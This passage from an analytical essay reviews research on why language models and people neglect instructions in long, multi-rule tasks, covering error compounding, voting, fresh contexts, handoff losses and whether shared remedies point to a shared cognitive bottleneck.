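| A check after each step that catches and repairs 70% of errors | 0.3% | 74% |
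| Three attempts at each step, with a majority vote | 0.03% | 97% |
| Three attempts at the whole job, with a vote at the end | – | 30% |

The last row is worse than a single attempt because at least two of the three complete runs must be faultless. Voting on each step works so well because two calls rarely err on the same step, which depends on their errors being independent.

Suppose one customer's address looks very like the finance office's, and the model makes the same mistake on that line 60% of the time. A majority vote over three attempts is then right only 35% of the time, compared with 40% for a single attempt. The chance of completing the whole job without error therefore can't exceed 35%, even if the other 99 steps are all correct.

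Real failures cluster like this. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met all the rules. The largest gains were 22 to 24 percentage points, but they would have been 51 to 54 if the attempts had been independent. A program picked out the successful attempt, so an agent without such a checker would gain less.

### Execution when the plan is supplied

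One error can also lead to another. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning. Each model got a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, and they stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. But when they had to look up numbers and keep a running total, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. The models had the plan and the numbers in front of them and could do each operation separately, so the trouble came from doing both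 at once.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models still did worse than at the start when the history was error-free, so the length of the conversation accounted for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still got worse when the history contained errors.

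This effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, is a strong argument for fresh calls. Seeing a column of mistakes may make a person more careful, but a model that continues text may continue the mistakes. When they kept only the most recent turns in the context, Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer. This remedy suits the task unusually well because the model can continue from the latest total alone. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because the rechecking filled the context and introduced new errors.

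The experiments also compared a few long turns with many short ones, keeping the total number of steps the same. Neither was consistently better. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma 3 12B did best at the two extremes and badly in between. Splitting a task into smaller turns may not help if the old text stays in the context.

Reasoning removed the effect of past errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their history was all correct or all wrong. The reason may be how developers train them, or that the software had removed their reasoning from earlier turns. When models had to add a long list of numbers in one turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If steps are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. Those models are more than a year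 old, so length alone is now a weaker reason to divide simple work.

The models kept trying to add and got the total wrong, so this isn't strictly neglect. But neglect could spread in the same way, with each email that omits finance making the next omission more likely.

### A million single moves

The most extreme division is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which uses the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

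Each call gave the model, GPT-4.1 mini, only the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call. For every move, the software collected answers until one had appeared three more times than any other.

The chance that the right answer wins such a vote is

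1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ),

where *k* is the required lead. (This assumes the worst case, in which all wrong answers are the same.) At 99.9% accuracy, a lead of three reduces the errors to about one in a billion moves, and the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error is 99.9%. Without voting it is practically zero. At 99% accuracy, a lead of three gives only a 34% chance of finishing, but a lead of four raises it to 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer job needs only a few more votes per step.

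The system solved the puzzle without an error. Voting on larger parts would have taken far more computation, because when each call produces many moves, two calls agree only if every move matches.

Meyerson and colleagues cite a test of 10,000 moves in which no move went wrong in both of two separate runs. This is weak evidence that errors are independent, because at roughly one error per thousand moves, shared errors would be rare even if errors were quite strongly related. The full run gave better evidence: when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict. Discarding those answers, along with any very long ones, reduced the number of shared errors, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

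The puzzle is also nearly ideal for dividing into parts. A few lines describe the whole position, so nothing the next call needs is lost. The strategy is known and included in every prompt, and every step is of the same kind. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can carry out a very long task if someone else has divided it correctly. It offers little reassurance about neglect, because if a rule is missing from the prompt, all the votes will probably go to an answer that breaks it.

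Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, where it only slightly improved Gemma 3 12B's running totals. Without reasoning, models failed when they had to add even two numbers per turn, and voting can't correct a step that most attempts get wrong. All the votes were also based on the same conversation, including its earlier mistakes.

### A ledger in parts of five

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compared one long context with a series of fresh ones on a task whose parts depend on each other, which neither of those experiments did. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, processed ledger transactions one per call and kept a running balance. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, for example to reverse a deposit from three to twelve steps before.

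One version of the agent worked through the ledger in a single growing conversation. The other started a fresh context after every five transactions, beginning with a note from the previous context that gave the balance, any money on hold and the last twelve transactions. Both versions worked through the same 100 ledgers at each length, and the table shows how often each got the final balance right.

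| Transactions | One growing conversation | Fresh context every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

In the growing conversation, the share of steps that went wrong rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens of context to 71% above 36,000. Some of those calls reached their text limit, but the divided version still did better when Anchan and Sen excluded the ledgers where this happened.

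This is good evidence that fresh contexts can help, at least for a small model with little reasoning. It doesn't show whether they help by shortening the context or by removing the model's earlier mistakes, because they do both. The note was also unusually well designed. It listed twelve transactions, and no transaction referred back more than twelve steps, so whoever wrote its instructions knew exactly what the next context would need.

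Fresh contexts did not stop errors in the notes from spreading. Some transactions were fees, calculated as a percentage of the balance. In the divided version, the failure rate for fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth, although the arithmetic was no harder. Once a note contained a wrong balance, every later fee based on it was wrong too, and nothing in the next context showed that the balance was wrong.

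### Rules far away, and rules one at a time

A separate test by Anchan and Sen measures something closer to neglect. They gave the same model arithmetic problems and told it to finish with a line stating the answer in a fixed format. This instruction came at the start of the context and the problem at the end, with varying amounts of irrelevant prose between them. The table shows the number of failures among 200 answers at each length.

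| Tokens in the context | Wrong number | Answer line missing |
|---|---|---|
| 107 | 11 | 0 |
| 2,117 | 10 | 1 |
| 8,023 | 11 | 10 |
| 31,641 | 7 | 13 |
| 63,129 | 12 | 51 |

The model's arithmetic hardly changed, but in the longest context it left the required line out of a quarter of its answers. The number was right in 47 of those 51 answers. The model always followed the instruction in the shortest context, and the instruction was still present in the longest, so this is about as clear a case of instruction neglect as any in the literature.

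The shortest context is roughly what the model would receive in a fresh call, so a fresh call should prevent most of these omissions. Repeating the instruction next to the problem would be simpler and might work as well. Anchan and Sen expect it to work as well but did not test it.

When a task is hard because it has many rules, the obvious way to divide it is to apply them one at a time. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SWE-IF* with 31 models that wrote programs under five style rules, such as a maximum line length or a set format for comments. In one condition, the model got the task and all five rules in a single prompt. In the other, it first wrote the program without any rules, then received one rule per turn and revised the program each time.

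Models followed more of the rules when they received them one at a time, but they also broke more programs. On everyday programming tasks, giving five rules at once reduced the share of working programs by an average of 5.8% in relative terms, while giving them one at a time reduced it by 9.3%. The effect varied considerably between models. Claude 4 Opus produced slightly more working programs with five rules at once than with none, but 3.8% fewer when the rules came one at a time. With o4-mini, successive rules broke slightly fewer programs than simultaneous ones.

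These results seem to contradict those of Laban and colleagues, whose models did much worse when a request arrived in pieces. The difference may be in what the pieces contained. Laban and colleagues' models lacked facts they needed for the first answer, whereas Zhong and colleagues began with a complete task and added only requirements that a model could apply to a finished program.

Models in the second condition also got five extra chances to improve their work, which may explain the better compliance, rather than the division of the rules. Vasileva tested an extra chance without division by showing models their own answer again and having them check it against all the rules at once. The share of fully compliant answers rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus. So for some models, a second look is enough to produce part of the gain.

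A clean experiment would give two groups the same number of passes over a draft. One group would get all the rules in every pass, and the other would get one rule per pass. Using fresh calls in half of each group would also show whether the earlier text affects the result. None of these studies did this, but *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) describes a suitable collection of 538 requests, each with ten rules that a program can check.

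### Requirements that span the parts

The broken programs illustrate a general problem with successive passes, since each pass can undo the work of earlier ones. In the earlier example of a quote with eight requirements, the agent got everything right 43% of the time without a check and 78% of the time with one good final check. Suppose the agent instead makes eight passes, one for each requirement, and every pass meets its own requirement but has a 2% chance of breaking each requirement already dealt with. The first requirement has to survive seven later passes, the second six, and so on, which makes 28 chances of damage. The probability that all eight requirements survive is 0.98²⁸, or 57%, which is lower than the 78% achieved with a single final check. These rates, like the earlier ones, are invented.

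The scaffold can prevent some of this damage by limiting what each pass can change. A call that returns only an address line can't alter the price. But this works only for requirements that concern one part of the quote. The 200-word limit applies to the whole quote, so a call that adds the delivery date can exceed it undetected. Tone and consistency also depend on the whole quote. Requirements like these need a final pass over all of it, which has to handle several rules at once.

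A rule can also fail to reach the part of the task where it applies. If the user tells the main agent to copy finance on every quote, a subagent has that rule in its context only if the main agent passes it on or the subagent's system prompt includes it. If neither happens and the subagent leaves finance out, this isn't neglect, because the subagent never received the rule.

### Information lost between parts

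Handoffs lose facts as well as rules. Anchan and Sen estimated how often a handoff caused failure by running the same five transactions twice, once in the original conversation and once from a note, and adjusting for the difference in length. They estimated that notes of about 137 tokens caused roughly 7% of the five-step parts to fail, compared with about 4% for notes of 183 tokens and about 1.5% for notes of 255 tokens. These estimates are very uncertain, and the range for the 183-token notes includes zero.

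Every division therefore involves a trade-off. With *m* steps in each part, the handoff costs *h*/*m* per step. But longer parts also mean longer contexts, and if each step raises the failure rate of the following ones by *c*, the average extra cost is about *cm*/2. The sum is smallest when the two costs are equal, which gives

*m* = √(2*h*/*c*).

For the ledger, *h* was about 0.036 and *c* about 0.0032, so the best length was 4.8 steps. Anchan and Sen had chosen five before they measured anything. The close match is partly luck, given how uncertain *h* is, but the formula still shows that parts should be longer if notes lose more information or if the model copes better with long contexts.

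Even a good summary can leave out the evidence needed to correct a mistake. *MiroFlow* (2026) reports that dividing work among several agents usually improved results on research tasks, but that a single agent did better on GAIA, a set of questions whose steps depend closely on each other. In one example, an agent drew a wrong conclusion from a low-resolution image. A single agent could return to the image and correct itself, but the next agent in the divided system had only the conclusion and accepted it. *LEAD* (2026) is about the same weakness, which its title calls a "no-recovery bottleneck". It tested dividing the Towers of Hanoi and a similar puzzle into one step per model call.

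### Who divides the task, and at what expense

Dividing a task well can greatly improve a model's performance. Anchan and Sen describe an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that included a task with several investors' transactions scattered through long tables of prices. When an expert divided the work by investor, with separate calls to extract the data and do the calculations, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5 and the cost rose by only 16%. Using software to divide the task raised the score by at most 6.6 points and cost two to five times as much. GPT-4o gained almost nothing even from the expert's division, presumably because it couldn't do the parts reliably.

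Dividing a task can reduce the amount of text a model processes, because a model in one long conversation rereads the whole conversation at every step. For ledgers of 100 transactions, the single conversation processed 2 million tokens of input per ledger and the divided version 200,000, while both wrote about the same amount. On shorter ledgers, the notes made the divided version write more, up to twice as much for 20 transactions. Services often charge less for text that a model has already processed, so the saving in money may be smaller than the saving in tokens. Voting adds processing, because a lead of three requires at least three calls for every step.

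### When one agent does better

In theory, a single agent that used its whole context perfectly would never do worse than a series of agents passing summaries, because a summary can't contain more information about the task than the conversation it summarises. Dividing a task can help only because real models use long contexts imperfectly, or because the divided version uses more computation.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) removes the second advantage by giving single agents and multi-agent systems the same reasoning budget. Single agents did better on questions that require combining several facts. Division became competitive when the experimenters damaged the single agent's context, and replacing correct information with misleading text had a stronger effect than deleting text. This suggests that division is more useful when a context contains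 things that could mislead the model than when it is merely long. For the agent with the quotes, an old email in which someone told it not to copy finance might do more harm than a long price list.

Recent results from working agents are mixed. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps. On 90 tasks it succeeded 79.4% of the time, but only 53.3% when the work was not divided among several agents. Removing any other single component made no significant difference. However, the undivided version also lacked the part that detects when the agent is stuck in a loop, which may account for some of the drop.

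Current models seem to do better on programming tasks when the work is not divided. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) compared a single agent with several general methods of dividing work, using GPT-5.6 Luna and one other model. The general methods consistently did worse than the single agent on two sets of programming tasks, but division appeared to help on research tasks and a set of everyday jobs. The paper attributes this to the parts of a program depending on each other too much to separate cleanly, whereas someone looking up ten companies can research each one separately. A method that took these dependencies into account did about as well as the single agent on programming, so its advantage over the general methods there came from avoiding bad divisions.

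The scores in that comparison measure how often whole tasks were finished, not how often either version ignored an instruction. An agent given undivided tasks could finish more programs and still forget more of its standing rules. The formula for the best length of a part predicts that fewer tasks will be worth dividing as models get better at using long contexts, but Anchan and Sen measured it on only one small model, and its result depends on what counts as a failure. In their arithmetic test, a developer who counted only calculation errors, and not missing answer lines, would have seen no reason to divide the work.

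## Does a shared remedy show a shared bottleneck?

People and language models respond to many of the same remedies, so it is tempting to conclude that they neglect rules for the same reason. The argument has three premises:

1. The remedies for people and for models are the same in kind.
2. These remedies reduce neglect in both.
3. The best explanation is that people and models have a limit in common, which the remedies relieve or bypass.

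Mittal reasons similarly and presents the results with models as matching three findings about prospective memory in people: demanding work makes people forget their intentions, prominent cues help them remember, and they forget delayed actions more often than continuous ones. Mittal calls the similarity a functional analogy and suggests that the reminder sentence works as a retrieval cue, as a reminder would for a person.

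### What people and models might share

A "common limit" could mean the same mechanism, the same abstract limit or only the same task demand.

If people and models share a mechanism, corresponding parts fail in corresponding ways. For example, if a person neglects a rule because a control system in the frontal lobes does not activate it, a model with the same mechanism would need a component that normally activates rules but failed to activate this one.

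Systems with no parts in common can share an abstract limit. For example, a shop with one till and an office with one printer both have queues, and the same mathematics describes them. In the case of neglect, the shared limit might be that many requirements compete to control one action and the system cannot give all of them enough weight.

The weakest possibility is that humans and models share only the task. The chance of rolling a die eight times without getting a six is (5/6)⁸, or 23%. With three rolls it is 58%. Rolling fewer times improves the odds without relieving any bottleneck in the die. Similarly, a job with eight requirements gives a clerk or a model eight chances to slip, and a shorter list would help both even if they had nothing else in common.

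Comparing rules to rolls of a die also suggests a way to tell a task demand from a limit. A six is no more likely on one roll because seven more rolls are coming. So if a person or model breaks a particular rule more often when there are other rules to follow, the extra chances to make a mistake do not explain the increase, which points to a limit.

### Whether the remedies are the same in kind

Restating a rule to a model adds text to its input. That text stays there word for word unless the software removes it, and the model can use it at every later step. A person has to listen to the rule, understand it and remember it, and can then rely only on that memory. Restatement can therefore fail if the person wasn't listening, but it can also keep working long after they heard the rule.

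Cues differ even more between humans and models. A tone interrupts someone who is absorbed in a job and gives them a moment to think. A model computes nothing between messages, so a message to "stop and review" gives it no such moment and only adds text for it to continue from.

Division is the remedy that differs most between humans and models. A clerk who does the address lines after lunch still remembers the morning's quotes and discounts, whereas a fresh model call contains nothing of the earlier work unless the scaffold passes it on. The human equivalent would be giving the address lines to a different clerk. Checklists are probably the closest match, since both the clerk and the model use an external written record.

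Many experiments with models also change several things at once. Mittal's most successful reminder prompt left out the original writing task, and the fresh contexts in Anchan and Sen's ledgers removed old mistakes as well as old text. When Mittal varied only the reminder sentence, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that restatement works in models is therefore weakest in the experiment that most resembles restatement to a person.

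Research on people has the same problem. Goal Management Training combines stopping, reviewing and dividing, and everyone who repeated the rule in the letter-monitoring task also had a break. So the first premise holds only loosely, and the evidence for the second is much stronger for combined remedies than for any single one.

### Reasoning from treatment to cause

Doctors sometimes give a treatment first and infer the illness from the patient's response. This works well only if the treatment helps with one illness and not with others that look like it. Nitroglycerin, for example, can relieve chest pain from the heart by widening blood vessels. But it also relaxes the muscle of the esophagus, so it can relieve pain from a spasm there. A patient who feels better after taking it may have either condition.

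Restatement can help people with unrelated problems, so a shared benefit doesn't show a shared bottleneck. On a phone call, for example, reading out a number twice helps a listener who is hard of hearing and also one whose pen ran out halfway through.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes a failure that people and models may share and a remedy that seems to help both. People concentrating on one task can miss something obvious. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules did not report a picture of a gorilla in it, though many had looked straight at it.

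Shin gave four models 64 written radiology cases, each with a nodule and a dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported the dangerous finding less often, from 8% of cases for GPT-4o to 53% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

In a smaller test of 24 cases, a separate critic with open-ended instructions recovered every finding the models had omitted. Shin also cites a study in which neuroradiologists overlooked lesions on a routine reading, while readers told to look for lesions found them in the same images. A second reading with different instructions helps in both settings.

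Shin nevertheless argues that the causes probably differ. Transformers do not have the human bottleneck in attention, and the narrow request seems to affect what a model reports, not what it can perceive. This argument rests on how transformers are built, since Shin did not look inside the models. But it is plausible, because a person who missed the gorilla usually can't describe it when asked afterwards, whereas a model still has the full text of the case in its context. (This isn't instruction neglect, because nobody had told the models to mention other findings.)

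A little arithmetic shows how much a shared remedy can reveal. Suppose a remedy relieves a proportion *q* of all the limits that might cause neglect. If people and models have the same limit, the remedy works in both with probability *q*. If their limits are unrelated, it works in both with probability *q*². Success in both therefore favours a common limit by a factor of

*q* / *q*² = 1/*q*.

If a remedy relieves nine in ten possible bottlenecks, finding that it helps both humans and language models raises the odds of a shared bottleneck by a factor of only 1.1, which is almost no evidence. If it relieves one in ten, the factor is 10. Restating a rule or making a task smaller would help with nearly any bottleneck, so the success of either remedy in both groups is very weak evidence of a shared one.

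### What a pattern of results adds

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the evidence is a pattern of successes and failures, not one success. If a remedy fails in both people and models, that favours a common limit by a factor of 1/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the remedy works. So when a remedy that usually works fails in both, that can be stronger evidence than if it had succeeded in both. A remedy that works in one and fails in the other counts against a common limit.

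Suppose six remedies each relieve half of all possible limits, and people and models respond alike to all six. Each match doubles the odds that the two share a limit, so all six multiply the odds by 2⁶, or 64.

Real experiments are much less decisive. If each has a one in five chance of giving the wrong answer, two experiments on the same limit agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while experiments on unrelated limits agree half the time. Each match therefore multiplies the odds of a shared limit by only 1.36, and six matches multiply them by about 6. With five matches and one mismatch, the factor is about 3. These figures still overstate the evidence because they treat the remedies as independent, and a checklist that restates a rule isn't independent of restatement.

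The table applies this approach to six features of neglect.

| Feature | People | Models | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule always available | Notes on the table did not prevent neglect | Models break rules that are still in their context | Yes |
| Load during the task | Easier trials helped little, but a fast pace hurt older adults | Added work usually lowered compliance | Unclear |
| Change over time | A wrong habit settled within about ten trials | A persona was still fading at the 28th message | No |
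| After a first success | Relapses were rare in letter monitoring | Agents followed a rule, then dropped it | No |
| Content-free cues | Tones and texts gave some benefit | A general reminder had about two thirds of the effect of the full text | Roughly |
| Regrouped instructions | No reliable difference | Mittal and Vasileva did not test this | Unknown |

Having a rule available is clearly not enough for people or models to follow it. The brain recordings in *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials* suggest a deeper similarity. Complex instructions did not weaken the recorded patterns for the rules, so the researchers suggest that the recorded part of the prefrontal cortex may hold rules in a declarative form, as facts a person can state, rather than in the procedural form that produces an action. A model's context also holds rules as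 statements, which the model still has to turn into output. But this could be true of almost any system that stores its instructions in one place and acts on them in another.

The effects of load are harder to compare. Duncan and colleagues concluded that neglect depends on the complexity of the full set of instructions, not on the demands of a single trial. Mittal's models did worse when they had more to do. So Mittal's results resemble findings about prospective memory but seem to conflict with Duncan's on goal neglect.

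The conflict may not be real, because every arithmetic problem Mittal added gave the model both more instructions to read and more work to do. Separating the two would require describing an extra task in the prompt and then telling the model it won't come up. People in Duncan's 2008 experiments neglected more under that condition, but Mittal did not test it. Tschentscher and colleagues' design would also suit models, because it varied how many rules people learned while only one applied at a time.

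Neglect also develops differently over time in people and models. People who failed in Bhandari and Duncan's experiments settled into their mistake early. In the persona conversations of Leins and colleagues, the models began in character and were still drifting out of it when the conversations ended. Dongre and colleagues had found that drift levelled off. Leins and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their conversations lacked reminders of the persona, whereas the shop assistant in Dongre and colleagues' study kept mentioning the customer's goal. They did not test this explanation.

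The contrast comes partly from the tasks. Each new screen of vehicles was as easy to read as the last, but the model's context grew with every message. A fairer test would give a model the same short trials in a context of constant length. The model might then keep repeating a mistake much as people do, since Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier errors led to more errors.

People who obeyed the plus or minus sign once in the letter-monitoring task hardly ever ignored it again. By contrast, Bui's coding agent ran the tests after each change at first but later stopped. Sending more reminders did little to make their effect last. In extra runs by Leins and colleagues, increasing the general reminders from three to five changed the average decline from 2.66 to 2.40 points per rating, and five copies of the full persona changed it from 2.19 to 2.12. But the software deleted each message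 after one reply, so the reminders could not accumulate. People don't always keep following a rule after one success either. Students in the Stroop task needed about four reminders before the benefit lasted.

Content-free cues are the most interesting match, because they can work only if the person or model already has the rule. Leins and colleagues point out that their general reminder left the model to recover the persona from its system prompt and apply it, while the full text put the persona right beside the next reply. The full text worked slightly better, perhaps because recovering the persona takes some effort, but they did not measure that effort. The experiments are also incomplete, because neither Manly and colleagues nor Fish and colleagues had a group that received the full rule at the same moments as the cues, and Leins and colleagues did not test an irrelevant message.

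Regrouping the instructions may have made little difference to people because many of them rearranged the rules themselves. A similar experiment could give a model the rules for vehicles and books either in separate lists or interleaved. Interleaving might do more harm to a model that has to answer at once than to one that reasons in writing, because the second could rearrange the rules before it starts. The experimenter could also see it rearrange them.

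If we count availability and content-free cues as matches, and the changes over time and after a first success as mismatches, the earlier calculation gives 1.36² × 0.64², or about 0.76, which is hardly any evidence either way. The factor of 0.64 is the 32% chance that experiments on a common limit disagree, divided by 50%.

### The case for a shared abstract limit

The best argument for a common limit starts from what any system must do to follow many rules, rather than from the remedies. Bhandari and Duncan argue that choosing an action means searching through possible actions, and that this search grows quickly as the task becomes more complex. Six yes-or-no decisions have 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations if a person considers them together. Splitting them into two groups of three leaves 8 + 8, or 16, to consider, and taking them one at a time leaves 12. Any system that follows many rules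 therefore has to pick out the few that matter now and set the others aside.

Bhandari and Duncan took this idea partly from early research on artificial intelligence. Duncan's 2010 review, *The multiple-demand (MD) system of the primate brain*, also compares how the brain assembles sub-tasks with the structured problem-solving of symbolic AI, in which programs work through explicit rules and goals. Although this work wasn't about language models, it shows that a leading account of human neglect describes a problem that isn't specific to brains.

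Mittal hypothesizes a version of this view for models, which Mittal calls representational competition. A demanding task comes to dominate the model's internal state and leaves the formatting rule with too little influence on the next word. Mittal compares this to a person so absorbed in a job that they stop watching for the moment to act. Baddeley and Duncan describe a similar competition in people, between goals of different weights.

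The search argument alone can't distinguish an abstract limit from a task demand, because the number of combinations is a property of the task. How often a system breaks each rule is better evidence. Vasileva's models followed a given rule much less often when it was one of eight than when it was the only rule. Mittal's results allow a similar comparison, using averages over three amounts of arithmetic.

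| Model | Kept a single rule | Expected to keep all five | Kept all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 99% | 95% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 93% | 71% | 62% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The middle column is the single-rule rate raised to the fifth power, which is the expected rate if extra rules only added chances to slip. All three models did worse than that, though the gap for DeepSeek is small enough to be chance. Each average comes from about 60 prompts, and the one-rule prompts may have happened to contain easier rules.

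A task with many compatible rules does not by itself force a system to follow each one less well. An ordinary computer program that checks for eight errors in turn finds the eighth as reliably as if it were checking only for that one. The people in Tschentscher and colleagues' experiment also did worse on the current rule when they had learned others. This is the best reason to think that people and models have more in common than the task.

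Some rules also seem to interfere with each other more than others do. Mittal tested four pairs of rules that looked likely to conflict. Only one pair, a word limit and an exact number of bullet points, lowered compliance in all three models, by 15 to 22 points compared with ordinary pairs. Iveson and colleagues similarly proposed that rules interfere in people when they overlap. But writing an exact number of bullets within a word limit may simply be harder, so this resemblance adds only a little evidence for a shared bottleneck.

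### The case against

Several papers argue that transformers lack the part of the mind that fails in human neglect. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) compares the transformer to the hippocampus, a brain structure that stores and links memories. In the brain, a separate control system can hold back information, release it, or change access to it according to reward. In a plain transformer, attention ranks and retrieves information in the same operation, and no independent circuit oversees the result.

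*Unable to Forget* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments in which outdated information interferes with a model's retrieval of current information. As the interference grew, accuracy fell steadily to almost zero. The paper describes attention as a filter that works well enough against light interference but that the model can't strengthen on demand, unlike the control provided by the human prefrontal cortex. Leins and colleagues cite Patel and colleagues (2026) for much the same view, as one possible explanation of why personas fade.

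These arguments are fairly strong evidence against a shared mechanism. If a person neglects a rule because a control system is overloaded or damaged, a model that has no such system must neglect it for some other reason. *The Giant Hippocampus* draws on the philosopher Carl Craver to argue that explaining an ability requires identifying the parts that produce it. A large system that behaves like a person may have quite different parts, and knowing that both respond to reminders doesn't identify the parts of either.

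But a model's lack of a control system doesn't rule out an abstract limit shared with people. Requirements could compete in both, in a person because the control system is overloaded and in a model because it has none. The description of plain attention also may not fit current models well. Training can produce useful structures that nobody designed, and a model that reasons before answering can write out the relevant rule, which gives it some control over what it draws on next. This doesn't always work, since the reasoning model o4-mini still broke rules.

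Anchan and Sen's test offers a more direct objection to the abstract limit. In the test, a model often dropped a single formatting instruction when irrelevant prose filled most of its context. Competition among many requirements can't explain this, because there weren't many. The failure looks more like dilution or interference by other text.

If competition included any text that draws the model away from the rule, the limit would cover Anchan and Sen's result. But it would no longer be the limit that Duncan and colleagues proposed for people, which depends on how many rules a person has learned and how those rules fit together. It would also be hard to test, because almost any failure would fit it.

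In people, neglect is related to fluid intelligence. In Bhandari and Duncan's experiments, scores on the Culture Fair test of fluid intelligence correlated at .50 to .68 with accuracy on the rare exceptions, but at only .25 to .33 with accuracy on ordinary trials. In the 2012 study, Duncan and colleagues estimated that the correlation between these scores and the use of task rules would rise to .69 if the tests were perfectly reliable. If models have the same limit, those that are better at novel puzzles should neglect fewer rules, even among models that follow single rules equally well. Shin found that larger models didn't steadily improve on the radiology cases, but those cases involved a different failure, and a model's size isn't a measure of its fluid intelligence.

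### An experiment that crosses the remedies

A better test would give people and models the same task and vary restatement, cueing and division separately. Each person and model could write 40 short quotes under a set of compatible rules, with the finance rule applying to one quote in four. Before the main task, the experimenter would check that each could follow the finance rule when it was the only rule. The experimenter would also ask them to state the rule, questioning the models in a copy of the conversation, as Kruthof did.

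The remedies would work like this:

- For restatement, a message after every tenth quote would repeat the finance rule. The comparison group would get an equally long message about something else.
- For cueing, a message at random times would say to stop and review the instructions. The comparison group would get a neutral message of the same length at the same times.
- For division, people and models would write ten quotes and then do the ten address lines. The comparison group would finish each address line along with its quote.

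Switching each of the three remedies on or off gives eight groups. In the groups where the task is divided, some models would do the address lines in a fresh call and others in the same conversation. Likewise, some people would do their own address lines and others would do a colleague's, which is the closest human equivalent of a fresh call.

The experimenter would also vary the number of rules (three or eight) and the amount of irrelevant email to read. Neglect should depend on the number of rules if it comes from an abstract limit on competing requirements, and on the amount of text if it comes from dilution.

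| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Same mechanism | People and models benefit from the same remedies and combinations, and their neglect develops in the same way over the 40 quotes |
| Same abstract limit | In both, the finance rule suffers when there are more rules, division helps most with eight rules, and the remedies combine in the same way, though the benefits may last for different times |
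| Same task demand only | The finance rule fares no worse among eight rules than among three, in people or in models |
| Different limits | Extra rules do more harm to people, extra text does more harm to models, and the remedies combine differently |

Testing the remedies separately and together shows whether they prevent the same lapses. Suppose 40% of people neglect the finance rule with no remedy, and 20% do so with either restatement or division. If both remedies help the same people, combining them will still leave 20%. If each halves the neglect that the other leaves, the combination will leave 10%. Neither result alone would prove how many limits there are, because two partial remedies for one limit can add up. But if the combination left 20% of people and 10% of models neglecting the rule, we would have good reason to doubt that the remedies act on the same limit in people and models.

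The model half of this experiment would be easy to run, since software can repeat each condition thousands of times. The human half would need about 2,200 people, 550 in each of four groups, to have the usual 80% chance of telling 20% from 10% in the combined group while also estimating the effect of each remedy alone. That number covers only two remedies and one set of rules. Giving each person more quotes would not reduce it much, because someone who neglects a rule tends to keep neglecting it. Recruiting people with lower Culture Fair scores would reduce it more, since they neglect rules more often, but the results might not apply to everyone else.
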